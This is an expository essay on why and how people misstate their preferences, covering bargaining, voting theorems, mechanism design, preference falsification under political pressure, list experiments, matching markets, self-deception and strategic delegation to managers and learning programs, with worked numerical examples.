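The researcher Stuart Armstrong argues in *Lying in negotiations* that changing the formula would not solve the problem. His proof covers any rule that turns two reported utility functions and a disagreement point into an outcome. Suppose Xenia reports honestly and Yusuf knows her utility function. Call an outcome admissible if some report by Yusuf would lead to it. Yusuf then submits the report that leads to the admissible outcome he likes best.

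For example, suppose the seller honestly reports that the painting is worth 30 to him, and the buyer knows this. If both value money linearly, the Nash rule sets the price halfway between 30 and the value she reports. If she honestly reported 100, she would pay 65. She can get any price p between 30 and 65 by reporting 2p − 30 instead, so she can buy the painting for 31 by claiming that it is worth 32 to her.

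The harm a liar can do depends on which outcomes are admissible. Armstrong holds that under the Nash rule these are all the outcomes that both parties prefer to no deal. That is right if the liar can claim anything. Yusuf could then report y − 0.8, which implies that any share below 0.8 is worse for him than no deal, and the rule would give him 0.9. But he can't make that claim if everyone knows that he prefers any share, however small, to nothing. Xenia is then sure of at least half her highest utility, so the most Yusuf can get by lying is half the unit. Limits on what a liar can credibly claim may therefore protect an honest partner even if the formula stays the same.

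Armstrong also points out that a free choice among admissible outcomes need not make lying profitable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Xenia or Yusuf chooses the division. Yusuf's report matters only if he wins the toss, and then he gets the whole unit by telling the truth. This kind of rule, called random dictatorship, is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting. Armstrong suspects that all strategyproof bargaining rules are variants of it, which is too strong if taken literally. If a third party fixes a price of 50 before hearing from either side, and the painting changes hands only if both accept, neither can gain by lying and neither is a dictator. But a seller who values the painting at 60 will refuse to sell at that price, even to a buyer who values it at 100.

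The proof makes three assumptions that real bargains often violate: the liar knows his partner's utility, nobody checks his report, and the two never meet again. Armstrong suggests four remedies, most of which work by breaking one of these assumptions.

One remedy is to hide your own utility. Suppose the buyer thinks the seller's value is equally likely to be 30 or 50. The table shows the buyer's gain from three possible reports under the Nash rule, assuming that a seller who would only break even still sells.

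| She reports | Gain if the seller's value is 30 | Gain if it is 50 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (the truth) | 35 | 25 | 30 |
| 50 | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| 30 | 70 | 0 (no sale) | 35 |

The buyer still gains by lying, but her best lie is now more moderate. A seller with a value of 30 gets a price of 40, whereas a fully informed buyer would have pushed him down to about 30. Bargaining with many partners, another of Armstrong's remedies, works the same way, because a buyer who must give the same figure to two sellers, with values of 30 and 50, faces the same calculation. But a seller whose value is secret can lie too, and if both sides exaggerate, they may not trade at all.

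Armstrong's third remedy is to find out what the other party really values from their history, their reactions or, if they are a program, their code. It also involves avoiding risky trades with anyone who makes this difficult. If the remedy works, the parties lose nothing by it. However, a buyer who expects sellers to study her past purchases can turn down a few paintings she likes in order to look less keen.

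The last remedy is to use only rules that are hard to exploit, such as the fixed price. Armstrong calls this "the counsel of despair" because it gives up most of the gains from trade. Of the four remedies, only this one works against a liar who knows everything about his partner and whose claims nobody can check.

Repeated dealings also discourage lying, as Armstrong notes, because people become wary of a partner who has exploited them. The buyer gains 34 by paying 31 instead of 65. If the seller finds out and refuses her two later sales that would each have gained her 35, she loses 70, which is more than she gained by lying. But a well-chosen lie may give the seller no reason to check.

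### A lie that looks like a fair offer

*The Misrepresentation Game* (Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, AAMAS 2016) examines lies that leave the other party content. In its example, a man and a woman divide three apples and three oranges. He values every fruit at $5, while she values apples at $10 each and oranges at nothing. If both are honest, a fair deal gives her two apples and him everything else, so each gets a share they value at $20. If she instead claims to like all fruit equally, she can take the three apples and leave him the three oranges. This looks like an even split, but her share is worth $30 to her and his is worth only $15 to him.

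A negotiator who pretends to have the same priorities as the other side is telling what Gratch and colleagues call the "fixed-pie lie". It is easy to believe because negotiators tend to assume from the start that the other side wants the same things they do. Gratch and colleagues compared this lie with honesty in all 14,400 combinations of two people's rankings of five issues. A liar who knew the other's ranking never did worse than an honest negotiator, and if the issues were divisible, did better whenever the two rankings differed. The advantage was less reliable when the liar had to ask about the other's ranking and offer information in return. An early lie could rule out a better one later, and after certain numbers of questions an honest negotiator did best.

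To find out how people react to the lie, the researchers recruited 75 participants online and asked them to imagine negotiating over a basket of fruit. Each participant read a dialogue that ended with the same offer, but the opponent lied about their preferences, described them honestly or revealed nothing, depending on the group. Participants then decided whether to accept and gave ratings on five-point scales.

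| Opponent | Accepted the offer | Fairness of offer | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lied | 88% | 3.73 | 3.73 | 3.15 |
| Was honest | 58% | 2.81 | 3.12 | 3.04 |
| Revealed nothing | 56% | 3.04 | 3.26 | 3.19 |

The liar's advantages in acceptance and fairness were statistically significant, but those in satisfaction were not, and trust hardly differed. Participants who met the honest opponent could see that she was keeping most of the value for herself, so the experiment compares a liar with someone openly greedy. An honest person who offered a fairer division might have done better than either. The groups were also small, about 25 people each, and participants could not question the opponent.

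Gratch and colleagues propose one such test, which is to offer the reverse deal. The man could suggest that he take the apples and she take the oranges. If she really liked all fruit equally, she would not mind, but this deal is worth nothing to her.

### Voting and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Voters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. Shah and Micha's lecture slides on voting give an example with three voters and four options. Under the Borda count, a voter's first choice gets three points, the second two, the third one and the last none. Two voters rank the options b, a, c, d, and the third ranks them a, b, c, d. If all three report honestly, b wins with 8 points to a's 7. If the third voter reports a, c, d, b instead, b falls to 6 points and her favourite, a, wins.

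The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that no reasonable voting rule avoids this problem entirely. Suppose that voters may submit any ranking of the options, the rule picks a single winner without using chance, and at least three options can win. Then either one voter is a dictator, whose first choice among the possible winners always wins, or some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting her preferences.

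A case with two voters shows why. Suppose Xenia and Yusuf choose among a, b and c under a strategyproof rule. If each option can win, the rule never selects an option that both voters rank below the same alternative. Xenia reports a, b, c and Yusuf reports b, a, c. Both rank b above c, so c cannot win. Suppose a wins. Now let Yusuf report b, c, a instead. Both voters still rank b above c, so c cannot win. Nor can b, because Yusuf could then have gained by misreporting when his true ranking was b, a, c. So a still wins, although Yusuf now ranks it last. He would gain from any report that stopped a from winning, so under a strategyproof rule no report of his can do so.

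Xenia can therefore always get a. The same reasoning for the other pairs shows that one of the two voters can always get b, and one can always get c. In both cases it must be Xenia, because otherwise she and Yusuf could force different winners at once. This makes her a dictator, though Yusuf would have been the dictator if b had won at the start.

The theorem does not imply that every voter can gain by lying. Bonanno's *Misrepresentation of Preferences* describes a rule for three voters and three options in which one voter's first choice gets 1.5 points and the other two voters' first choices get 1 point each. The favoured voter can never gain by lying, but the others sometimes can. The theorem also does not show how often lying helps. The voter who buried b in the Borda example needed a good idea of how the others would vote, much as Armstrong's liar needs to know his partner.

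Asking for something other than rankings does not help either. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) derives the theorem from a wider result about games in which the players' utilities are left open. Only trivial games give every player a dominant strategy whatever her preferences are. But if some preferences are impossible, honesty can be a dominant strategy even in a nontrivial game. Suppose three colleagues set a thermostat, and each prefers temperatures closer to her own ideal. If their ideals are 18, 20 and 23 degrees and they adopt the median of the ideals they report, honest reports give 20. The colleague who wants 23 changes nothing by claiming 30, and claiming less than 20 would make the room colder.

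Rules that use chance can also remove the incentive to misreport, but they have drawbacks. Gibbard's *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977) describes two strategyproof examples. In a random dictatorship, an official draws one ballot from a hat and adopts its first choice. The other rule draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule based on rankings without ties is a lottery over rules that each either depend on only one voter's ballot or can select only from two fixed options. If there are at least three options, and the rule must never adopt one that everybody ranks below another, only lotteries over dictators remain. This supports a qualified version of Armstrong's conjecture. The fixed price of 50 for the painting leaves only two options, sale or no sale, and it avoids dictatorship by excluding other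 prices at which both sides would gain.

Random dictatorship can be wasteful as well. Suppose two people each value their own favourite at 1 and the other's favourite at 0, and both value a compromise at 0.9. Drawing a ballot gives each an expected utility of 0.5 and never selects the compromise. Tossing a coin for the whole unit is also wasteful for Xenia and Yusuf. The toss is worth 0.5 to each, while an equal division is worth 0.5 to her and 0.71 to him.

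### The revelation principle

Economists usually settle for a weaker kind of honesty, in which telling the truth is a best reply if everyone else does so too. This is much easier to achieve. Suppose a buyer and a seller submit sealed bids, and in equilibrium a buyer who values the painting at 100 bids 75, while one who values it at 70 bids 55. A mediator could ask each party for their true value and submit the equilibrium bid for them. If a buyer who values the painting at 100 told the mediator 70, the mediator would bid 55 for her. She could have bid 55 in the original game and would have done no better than by bidding 75, so she does best to tell the mediator the truth.

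The same construction works for any equilibrium of any mechanism, a result called the revelation principle. If people reach certain outcomes in equilibrium by bluffing or haggling, there is a mechanism that reaches the same outcomes by asking for their private information, and in which honesty is an equilibrium. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) credits Gibbard with the first version and Roger Myerson with the most general one. The principle is mainly useful in theory, because a researcher looking for the best rule for some purpose can search only among mechanisms in which people tell the truth, then translate the best one into a more realistic form.

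The buyer loses nothing by being honest with the mediator, because he shades her bid for her, but she has to trust him to do so. If the dealer runs the scheme and can raise his price once he hears 100, she has good reason to lie to him. Honesty may also be only one equilibrium among several, so the parties may end up in one that the designer did not intend. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the 2007 economics award presents this as a problem that the revelation principle left open.

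### Paying people to be honest

If people can pay each other, honesty can be a dominant strategy without a dictator. The best-known example is the second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the painting is worth 100 to our buyer and the best rival bid is 70. Any bid above 70 wins her the painting for 70, a gain of 30, while a bid of 60 loses it. If the best rival bid is 120, she can win only by paying 20 more than the painting is worth to her. Her bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays, so no bid is better for her than 100.

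The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG, extends this idea to other decisions. People report how much each outcome is worth to them, and the mechanism adopts the outcome o with the highest total. Each person pays the loss she causes the others, which is the highest total they could have had without her minus their total under o. Her net gain is therefore her own value for o plus the others' reported values for o, minus an amount she can't influence. If she reports honestly, the mechanism already maximises the sum of those values, so no lie can improve her result.

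For example, suppose a street can have a library or a pool. Ann values the library at 50 and the pool at nothing. Bob and Cas value the pool at 30 and 10, and the library at nothing. The library wins by 50 to 40, and Ann pays 40, which is what the others lose by not getting the pool. If Bob claimed to value the pool at 45, it would win by 55 to 50. He would then have to pay 40 for a pool worth 30 to him, because without him the others would have had 50 from the library, and now they have only 10.

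VCG escapes the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem because it assumes that everyone values money in the same simple way, which rules out many possible preferences. But Bob and Cas can still manipulate it together by both claiming 60. The pool then wins and neither pays anything, because one of their claims would have been enough. Ann's 40 also has to leave the street, because if Bob received part of it, he would have a reason to raise his claim so that she paid more. Strategyproofness only prevents people from getting a better outcome by lying, so they may still misreport because of social pressure or because they misunderstand the rules.

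Removing the incentive to misreport preferences can require a subsidy. Suppose a buyer values a painting at 100 and the seller values it at 30. Under VCG, the buyer pays the seller's value, 30, and the seller receives the buyer's value, 100. Neither can get a better price by lying, but someone else has to provide the remaining 70.

In 1983 Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other trading rule avoids this difficulty. They considered a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value, and whose possible values overlap, so that it is uncertain in advance whether they should trade. Either may walk away, and nobody outside the deal adds money. Then no mechanism has an equilibrium in which they trade exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does. The revelation principle allowed them to prove this by considering only mechanisms in which both parties tell the truth.

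If each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, the best such mechanism on average lets the two trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25, which captures about 84 per cent of the possible gains. The sealed-bid procedure with a price halfway between the bids achieves this in one of its equilibria, where the buyer bids two-thirds of her value plus 8⅓ and the seller asks for two-thirds of his plus 25. The buyer with a value of 100 then bids 75, the seller with a value of 30 asks for 45, and they trade at 60. If her value were 70 and his 50, she would bid 55 and he would ask for just over 58, so they would not trade, even though both would gain at a price of 60.

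## How far people's stated preferences depart from their private ones

People may lie about their preferences in a bargain or an election to change the outcome, but in everyday politics what one person says rarely affects the outcome. A woman who tells a neighbour whether she supports the government won't change who governs, but the wrong answer could lose her friends or a job. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for misrepresenting what one wants under perceived public pressure. It differs from strategic voting, because a voter in a secret ballot has no audience to please.

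### What a person gains by hiding a preference

On Kuran's account, someone deciding what to say in public may weigh how her words will affect the outcome, how other people will treat her, and how much she dislikes being untrue to herself. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, leaves out the outcome, because one person's influence on a whole society is negligible. (In a committee of five it would have to go back in.)

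His model places political positions on a scale from 0 (the government's programme) to 1 (the opposition's). A person's private preference x is the position she would take in a secret ballot, and her public preference y is the one she expresses. Her utility is R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|). R is the value of her reputation, which grows with the share of people who publicly take the same side, because members of a movement give one another company and support. N is the value of her integrity, which shrinks as y moves away from x.

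Suppose each of ten people has a private preference x and states a public preference y, where 0 means supporting the government and 1 means opposing it. Each person gets reputational utility equal to 10 times the share of the group publicly on the same side, and integrity utility of 10(1 − |x − y|). If a share S openly opposes the government, supporting it is worth 10(1 − S) + 10(1 − x) and opposing it is worth 10S + 10x. Opposing is at least as good when S ≥ 1 − x. If anyone who is indifferent opposes, someone with a private preference of 0.7 speaks out once three others have.

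| Person | 1 | Dora | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private preference | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Open opponents needed | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

The first person opposes the government even on her own. Nobody joins her, because Dora and the third person each need two open opponents and see only one. For Dora, supporting the government is worth 9 + 2 = 11 and opposing it is worth 1 + 8 = 9. Then the price of bread goes up, and Dora's private preference moves from 0.8 to 0.9. She now needs only one open opponent, so she speaks out. The third person now sees two opponents and joins them. That is enough for the fourth person to join, and so on until everyone except the tenth person openly opposes the government. The average private preference has risen from 0.53 to 0.54, while open opposition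 has grown from one person to nine.

Public opinion is misleading both before and after the change. At first, four of the five people who lean towards the opposition hide it. At the end, three people who lean towards the government pretend to oppose it. Kuran expects such people to claim after a revolution that they had wanted one all along, so interviews afterwards are poor evidence of what people wanted before.

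In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter defines a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before she does. In an extreme case from the classroom game *Tipping Points*, every student would revolt as soon as one other student did. The room stays peaceful even if the students are angry, because no one will go first. If one student then gets slightly angrier and becomes willing to go first, the whole class revolts. An observer would be wrong to infer that the students were content before the revolt, or that most of them changed their minds when it began.

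Dora's change of mind was enough to start a revolution only because someone was already speaking out. In most of the cases that Kuran analyses, even the opposition's keenest sympathisers won't speak out until others do, so private anger can grow for years without showing. A revolution then starts when something changes the rewards for taking sides, such as foreign money for the opposition, or when people learn that the opposition is larger than it looks. Kuran cites David Snyder and Charles Tilly, who found no correlation between collective violence and the degree of discontent in France between 1830 and 1960.

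Kuran developed the theory to explain why revolutions surprise even people with every reason to foresee them. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study described his position as very secure. As late as December 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applies the same explanation to the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989.

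Surprise fits the theory, but it would also fit if people had been content and quickly changed their minds. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to measure private preferences while the regime was still in power, which is when people have most reason to hide them.

### Counting hidden supporters

A list experiment asks a sensitive question without revealing any one person's answer. PONARS Eurasia's *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* describes an American example. Researchers showed one group a list of things that might make them angry, and showed a second group the same list plus a black family moving in next door. Respondents said how many items made them angry, but not which. In the South, the first group's average was 1.95 and the second's was 2.37. The researchers assigned the lists at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike, and the difference of 0.42 implies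 that the extra item angered 42 per cent of Southern respondents.

The protection is incomplete. If the sensitive admission is that you do not support a politician, an answer of zero reveals it. The method is also imprecise, because people's opinions of the other items add noise to the difference between the groups.

Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017), in *Is Putin's popularity real?*, used list experiments to test whether Russians were lying to pollsters about their president. In a January 2015 survey of about 1,600 people, respondents shown a list of three other politicians supported 1.11 of them on average, and those whose list also included Vladimir Putin supported 1.92. The difference puts his support at 81 per cent, compared with 86 per cent when interviewers asked directly. The list estimate had a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the five-point gap could easily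 be chance. Frye and colleagues concluded that most of his support was sincere.

The same researchers repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021, after Putin's ratings had fallen and the state had become more openly repressive. *Is Putin's Popularity (Still) Real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2022) reports much larger gaps, of up to 23 points. Taken at face value, the lists put his support below half. But the researchers also ran placebo experiments, in which the extra name was someone Russians had no obvious reason to lie about, such as Fidel Castro.

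| Extra name on the list | Direct question | List estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Putin, January 2015 | 86% | 79–81% |
| Castro, March 2015 | 60% | 51% |
| Putin, March 2021 | 63% | 40–44% |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% |
| Leonid Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% | 39% |
| Pavel Grudinin, a communist politician, June 2021 | 30% | 18% |
| Alexei Navalny, March 2021 | 22% | 23% |

The Castro result is more likely due to artificial deflation, a tendency to count too few items when a list gets longer, since it is hard to believe that a fifth of Russians were pretending to like him. In 2021, support estimated from the placebo lists was 60 to 64 per cent of the support stated in response to direct questions, and for Putin the figure was 63 to 70 per cent. On those figures, people who say they support Putin seem no less sincere than people who say they support Brezhnev.

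Navalny, the opposition leader whom the state had just arrested, is the exception. His supporters had good reason to hide their views, yet the list estimate of his support was about the same as the direct one. If the list undercounted his supporters as it did Castro's, his true support was well over a third. Or the undercount may vary between politicians in some unknown way, in which case these lists cannot measure anyone's popularity. Frye and colleagues do not know what caused the problem. They note that interviewers had switched from paper to tablets since 2015, and that a related project with online samples found a bias in the opposite direction. In a later version with data up to mid-2022, *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) judge that on balance Putin was roughly as popular as the polls suggested.

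A list experiment may be more reliable for comparing groups, because a bias that affects both groups equally cancels out. Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues gave some Russians information suggesting that Putin's popularity was low. This reduced his support both in direct answers and in a list experiment, which suggests that some people sincerely thought less of him once they believed others did. Kuran's model takes private preferences as given, but if they also depend on what other people seem to think, a regime that fakes its popularity may gain some real supporters.

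### When people misjudge one another

People who hide their preferences can also misjudge one another's, since each person hears only what the others say. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott surveyed 500 young married men in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30 men from the same neighbourhood. In private, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others in their session agreed.

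The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure for their session. Afterwards, every man chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had heard the figure, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of those who had not. Three to five months later, 16 per cent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the others. The difference in employment was small and not statistically significant.

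The men who changed their behaviour had probably not changed their minds about women working. They had learned that their neighbours would object less than they feared. An observer who looked only at whether the uninformed men signed up would have underestimated how many approved. The experiment does not show how many had lied to one another, because men who never discuss the subject could form the same false impression.

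### Misreporting when honesty is the best policy

Some people appear to misstate their preferences even in a strategyproof system, where nobody can get a better result by lying. *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures* (Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer, 2021) used data from the clearinghouse that assigns Israeli students to graduate programmes in psychology. Some programmes offered places with and without a scholarship, and applicants could rank the two separately. The scholarships came with no conditions, and the programmes could not see the rankings. Nearly a fifth of the applicants whose lists allowed the comparison either ranked an unfunded place above the same place with funding, or listed only the unfunded one.

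Few people can truly prefer not to receive a free scholarship, so these reports are almost certainly misleading. In most data, researchers cannot tell whether an odd ranking misstates someone's preferences or reflects unusual ones. Asking people separately what they want can help. Meisner's *Report-dependent utility and strategy-proofness* cites a study by Li Chen and Juan Pereyra that linked Mexican students' school applications to their survey answers. It found that 22 per cent of students did not rank their favourite school first, and that 23 per cent of those students would have got in if they had.

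Economists disagree about why people misreport their preferences. Many think that applicants misunderstand the rules. An applicant may believe that asking for money lowers her chances of admission, or that she wastes her first choice by naming a school she is unlikely to get into. Consistent with this, Shengwu Li found that people are more truthful when they choose in turn from the options still available, which makes it obvious that honesty is safe. But misreporting persists even when the stakes are high and the applicants are very able.

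Meisner proposes that applicants may understand the rules but dislike being rejected. Suppose a student values school A at 10 and school B at 8, and is sure of a place at B. She also gains 1 if she gets the school she ranked first, and loses 1 if she gets the one she ranked second. If her chance at A is p, ranking A first is worth 11p + 7(1 − p), and ranking B first is worth 9. She should therefore rank B first whenever p is below a half. If the gain and loss were only a tenth as large, she should still do so when p is below about 9 per cent. Other economists have proposed a similar theory in which applicants rank modestly to keep their hopes down and avoid disappointment.

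Hassidim and colleagues found that weaker applicants misreported their preferences more often, but this does not show why. Weaker applicants may understand the rules less well, and they also have more rejections to fear. Meisner predicts that people will report honestly when the school they like best is also the one most likely to admit them, whereas confusion about the rules could cause errors even then.

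The explanations also differ in what the student's list reveals about her preferences. If she is confused, the list is a mistake, and clearer instructions would correct it. If she fears rejection, the list is the best one for her, but it reflects how she feels about rejection as well as which schools she prefers. A school board that read it as a ranking of schools alone would wrongly conclude that she likes B better.

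### Hypothetical and real money

Economists often ask people what they would pay for something that has no market price, such as a cleaner river. They can check the answers against what people pay when the offer is real. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy et al., 2005) collected 83 such comparisons from 28 studies. The median ratio of hypothetical to actual payments was 1.35, and a few ratios were very large.

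At that ratio, a woman who would really pay 100 for a painting would say 135 in a survey. In the dealer's shop, she said 60. Whether she overstates or understates depends on what she expects the listener to do with her answer. If her answer cannot raise the price, she may overstate to seem generous or cultured, or in the hope of persuading a museum to buy the painting at someone else's expense.

She may also be sincere. Someone answering a hypothetical question can easily forget what else she wants to do with the money until she has to hand it over. We cannot tell from the ratio of 1.35 whether someone forgot or lied. The ratio is also a median across very different studies, so dividing one person's survey answer by it would not correct that answer.

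### Believing one's own misstatement

In *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception* (2011), William von Hippel and Robert Trivers argue that people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. A conscious liar may look nervous, and has to keep both the truth and her story in mind. Someone who believes her story avoids both problems, and others will probably blame her less if they find out it is false. On this hypothesis, people should deceive themselves more when they have someone to persuade.

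Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele (2019) tested that prediction in *Deception and Self-Deception*, using two experiments with a total of 688 participants. After participants did a difficult mental task, the researchers told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Before the meetings, everyone privately estimated their own performance. Those who expected to persuade someone were significantly more overconfident than the rest. The researchers also gave participants noisy feedback, which by chance made some more confident than others, and the more confident participants were more persuasive.

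This is good evidence that a reason to persuade others can change what people believe about themselves, and that the change can benefit them. It does not show that evolution produced the tendency for that purpose. The experiments also concerned test performance, where people's beliefs can be checked against their scores. If a man says that he works for his family's sake, and his colleagues suspect that he works for status, there is no score to settle who is right. His choices may provide some evidence, for example if he turns down a promotion that would have brought more money but a humbler title. But he could find some other reason for turning it down, and believe that too.

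### Lies as evidence of values

Stuart Armstrong suggests that lies about values could help an AI system learn what people value. When someone claims a value she does not hold, she often hesitates or grimaces, and others notice. These signs are puzzling if, as Armstrong argues, no amount of behaviour can reveal an irrational agent's preferences without further assumptions, because then nobody could check her claim. He explains them by proposing that people have a model of their own values and use much the same model to interpret others. On this account, people's values feel to them like facts, so lying about values produces the same signs as lying about facts.

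Engineers could train a system to detect lies about factual matters, where they know the truth, and then apply it to what people say about their preferences and morals. Statements flagged as lies would count as evidence that the speaker valued something else. The method assumes that the two kinds of lie resemble each other and that the system can learn the signs they share.

However, many false claims about values are not lies. Someone may sincerely believe she is kind to animals and fail to notice when she is not, even though it is obvious to everyone around her. The system would classify her as honest. If von Hippel and Trivers are right, this is a serious weakness, because people would be most likely to deceive themselves where they have most to gain from convincing others, and they would then show few of the signs the system uses.

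It is also hard to say what would make a vague claim a lie. "I value animals", for example, is compatible with almost anything a person might do. A claim to value animals more than economic growth is more informative, because it implies what the person would choose if the two conflicted.

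## Adopted utility: when it pays to act on other preferences

A lie about preferences helps only if somebody believes it. If the painting's buyer says that 60 is her limit, the dealer may correctly suspect that she would pay 75. If she instead sends a delegate who cannot go above 60, knowing that she values the painting at 100 doesn't help the dealer, because he can only sell for 60 or keep it.

The economist Thomas Schelling made this idea central to the study of bargaining in the 1950s. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling quotes his early statement of it, that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". According to Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, later game theorists credited Schelling with being the first to point out how much depends on whether a player can make firm commitments.

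Suppose the dealer would sell for anything above 30. If he and the buyer split the gains evenly, she pays 65. A delegate with a limit of 60 saves her at least 5, and one with a limit of 40 saves her at least 25. But if the dealer's own value is 45, the limit of 40 prevents a sale that would have given them a combined gain of 55. And if the dealer has told his assistant never to sell below 70, even the delegate with a limit of 60 can't make a deal.

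The dealer must also know about the limit before he settles on a price, and believe that nobody will change it. A delegate who can telephone for new instructions is not much use. Union leaders sometimes meet both conditions by announcing in public that they will resign if they don't get a certain pay rise. They would then lose their jobs if they accepted a lower offer, so they have a new reason to refuse it.

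A price limit covers only one decision. An employer who cannot foresee every situation can instead give her delegate a whole utility function to act on. Other people then respond to whatever that function leads him to do.

### Two firms and their programs

In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) give an example with two firms that sell the same product. Each firm uses a program that repeatedly decides how much to produce. The price is 1 minus the total quantity, and each unit costs 1/2 to make for both firms. Each firm tells its program what a unit costs, and the program learns from experience which quantity earns the most at that cost.

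If the other firm produces q₂, a program given a cost of x₁ maximises profit at that cost by producing q₁ = (1 − x₁ − q₂)/2. When both programs do this, the first produces (1 + x₂ − 2x₁)/3, where x₂ is the cost the second firm declared. So if a firm lowers its declared cost by 0.03, its own output rises by 0.02 and its rival's falls by 0.01. The table shows the results, with profits calculated from the true cost of 1/2.

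| Declared costs | Quantities | Price | True profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 and 1/36 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 and 1/64 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 and 1/50 |

A firm that declares 3/8 makes its program produce more than would be profitable if the rival's output stayed fixed, but the rival's program responds by cutting its output, which more than makes up for the loss. The rival can do the same. A firm's best declaration is (2 − x₂)/4, which is 3/8 against an honest rival and 2/5 against a rival that declares 2/5. Both firms therefore declare 2/5, and both earn less than if both had been honest. A firm that goes back to honestly declaring 1/2 while its rival stays at 2/5 earns even less, about 0.018 instead of 0.020.

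An economist might try to estimate the firms' costs from their output. A firm that maximises its profit produces until 1 − 2q₁ − q₂ equals its cost. With both quantities at 1/5, she would calculate a cost of 1 − 3/5 = 2/5, which is the cost the firms declared to their programs, not their true cost of 1/2. Two honest firms with true costs of 2/5 would produce the same amounts. She could distinguish the two cases from the accounts, since the honest firms would earn 1/25 each, twice as much. She could also work out the true cost if she knew that both firms had chosen their declarations strategically, but she couldn't learn that from the quantities.

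Kolumbus and Nisan prove that in two-firm markets of this kind, misreporting costs never raises the price. If both firms keep producing, neither gains overall from the misreporting. But a firm with lower costs can sometimes declare a cost so low that its rival stops producing, and then it earns more than it would if both were honest. Both firms are honest in equilibrium only if one of them would produce nothing anyway, or if neither has any production costs, since the model doesn't allow them to declare a cost below zero.

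Even a player with a dominant strategy can gain by misstating her preferences to her own program. Suppose Xenia chooses a row of a payoff table and Yusuf chooses a column, with Xenia's payoff listed first in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Bottom | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Xenia does better with the bottom row whatever Yusuf does. He responds with the left column, so she gets 2 and he gets 1. If she could commit to the top row, he would choose the right column, and she would get 3 and he would get 4. She can partly achieve this by telling her program that the top left cell is worth 5 to her. Over time, the programs play the top row half the time and the left column a quarter of the time, which gives her an average of 3 and him an average of 2. Kolumbus and Nisan's theorem covers every two-player game in which one player has a dominant strategy. That player has a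 reason to misreport her payoffs to her program if the outcome would be different with her moving first and the other player responding, provided that she can misreport enough of them.

Misreporting thus hurts both firms in the market and helps both players in Xenia's game. In matching pennies, one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. In a variant with uneven payoffs, either player can gain by misreporting alone, but in the equilibrium where both misreport, each gets only what they would have got if both had been honest. The main attraction of a second-price auction is that people who bid for themselves have no reason to misstate their values. Kolumbus and Nisan also report that people who bid through learning programs do have a reason to misstate their values to the program.

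### Managers who care about sales

Economists had already found the same effect with human managers. In 1985 John Vickers showed that a firm can earn more profit if its manager also cares about something else, such as output. Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, and separately Steven Sklivas, published similar results in 1987.

Alger and Weibull (2018) set out Fershtman and Judd's version in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*. Each owner pays her manager according to γ × profit + (1 − γ) × sales revenue. Costs reduce only the profit term, so the manager acts as if a unit cost only γ times as much as it does. For the two firms above, the equilibrium value of γ is 4/5, so the managers act as if a unit cost 4/5 × 1/2 = 2/5, the same cost that Kolumbus and Nisan's firms tell their programs.

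When firms choose prices instead of quantities, and their products are similar but not identical, a firm that raises its price encourages its rival to do the same. Fershtman and Judd found, as did Sklivas, that owners then discourage their managers from chasing sales, and both firms earn more than if their managers had maximised profit.

These results assume that each manager knows the other's contract. Suppose both managers have contracts that lead them to produce 1/5, but the contracts are secret. The second manager cannot see the first owner's contract, so he will produce 1/5 whatever it says, and she does best to tell her manager to maximise profit. Her manager then produces 3/20, and her profit rises from 0.020 to 0.0225. The second owner has the same incentive, and the only equilibrium is the original one, in which both firms produce 1/6.

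Learning programs respond to what the rival does, so they don't need a visible contract. If one firm secretly went back to declaring 1/2, its output would fall, the other program would raise its own output, and the first firm's profit would drop to 0.018. Repeated play can therefore replace a visible contract if a firm keeps the same declaration long enough for its rival to adapt.

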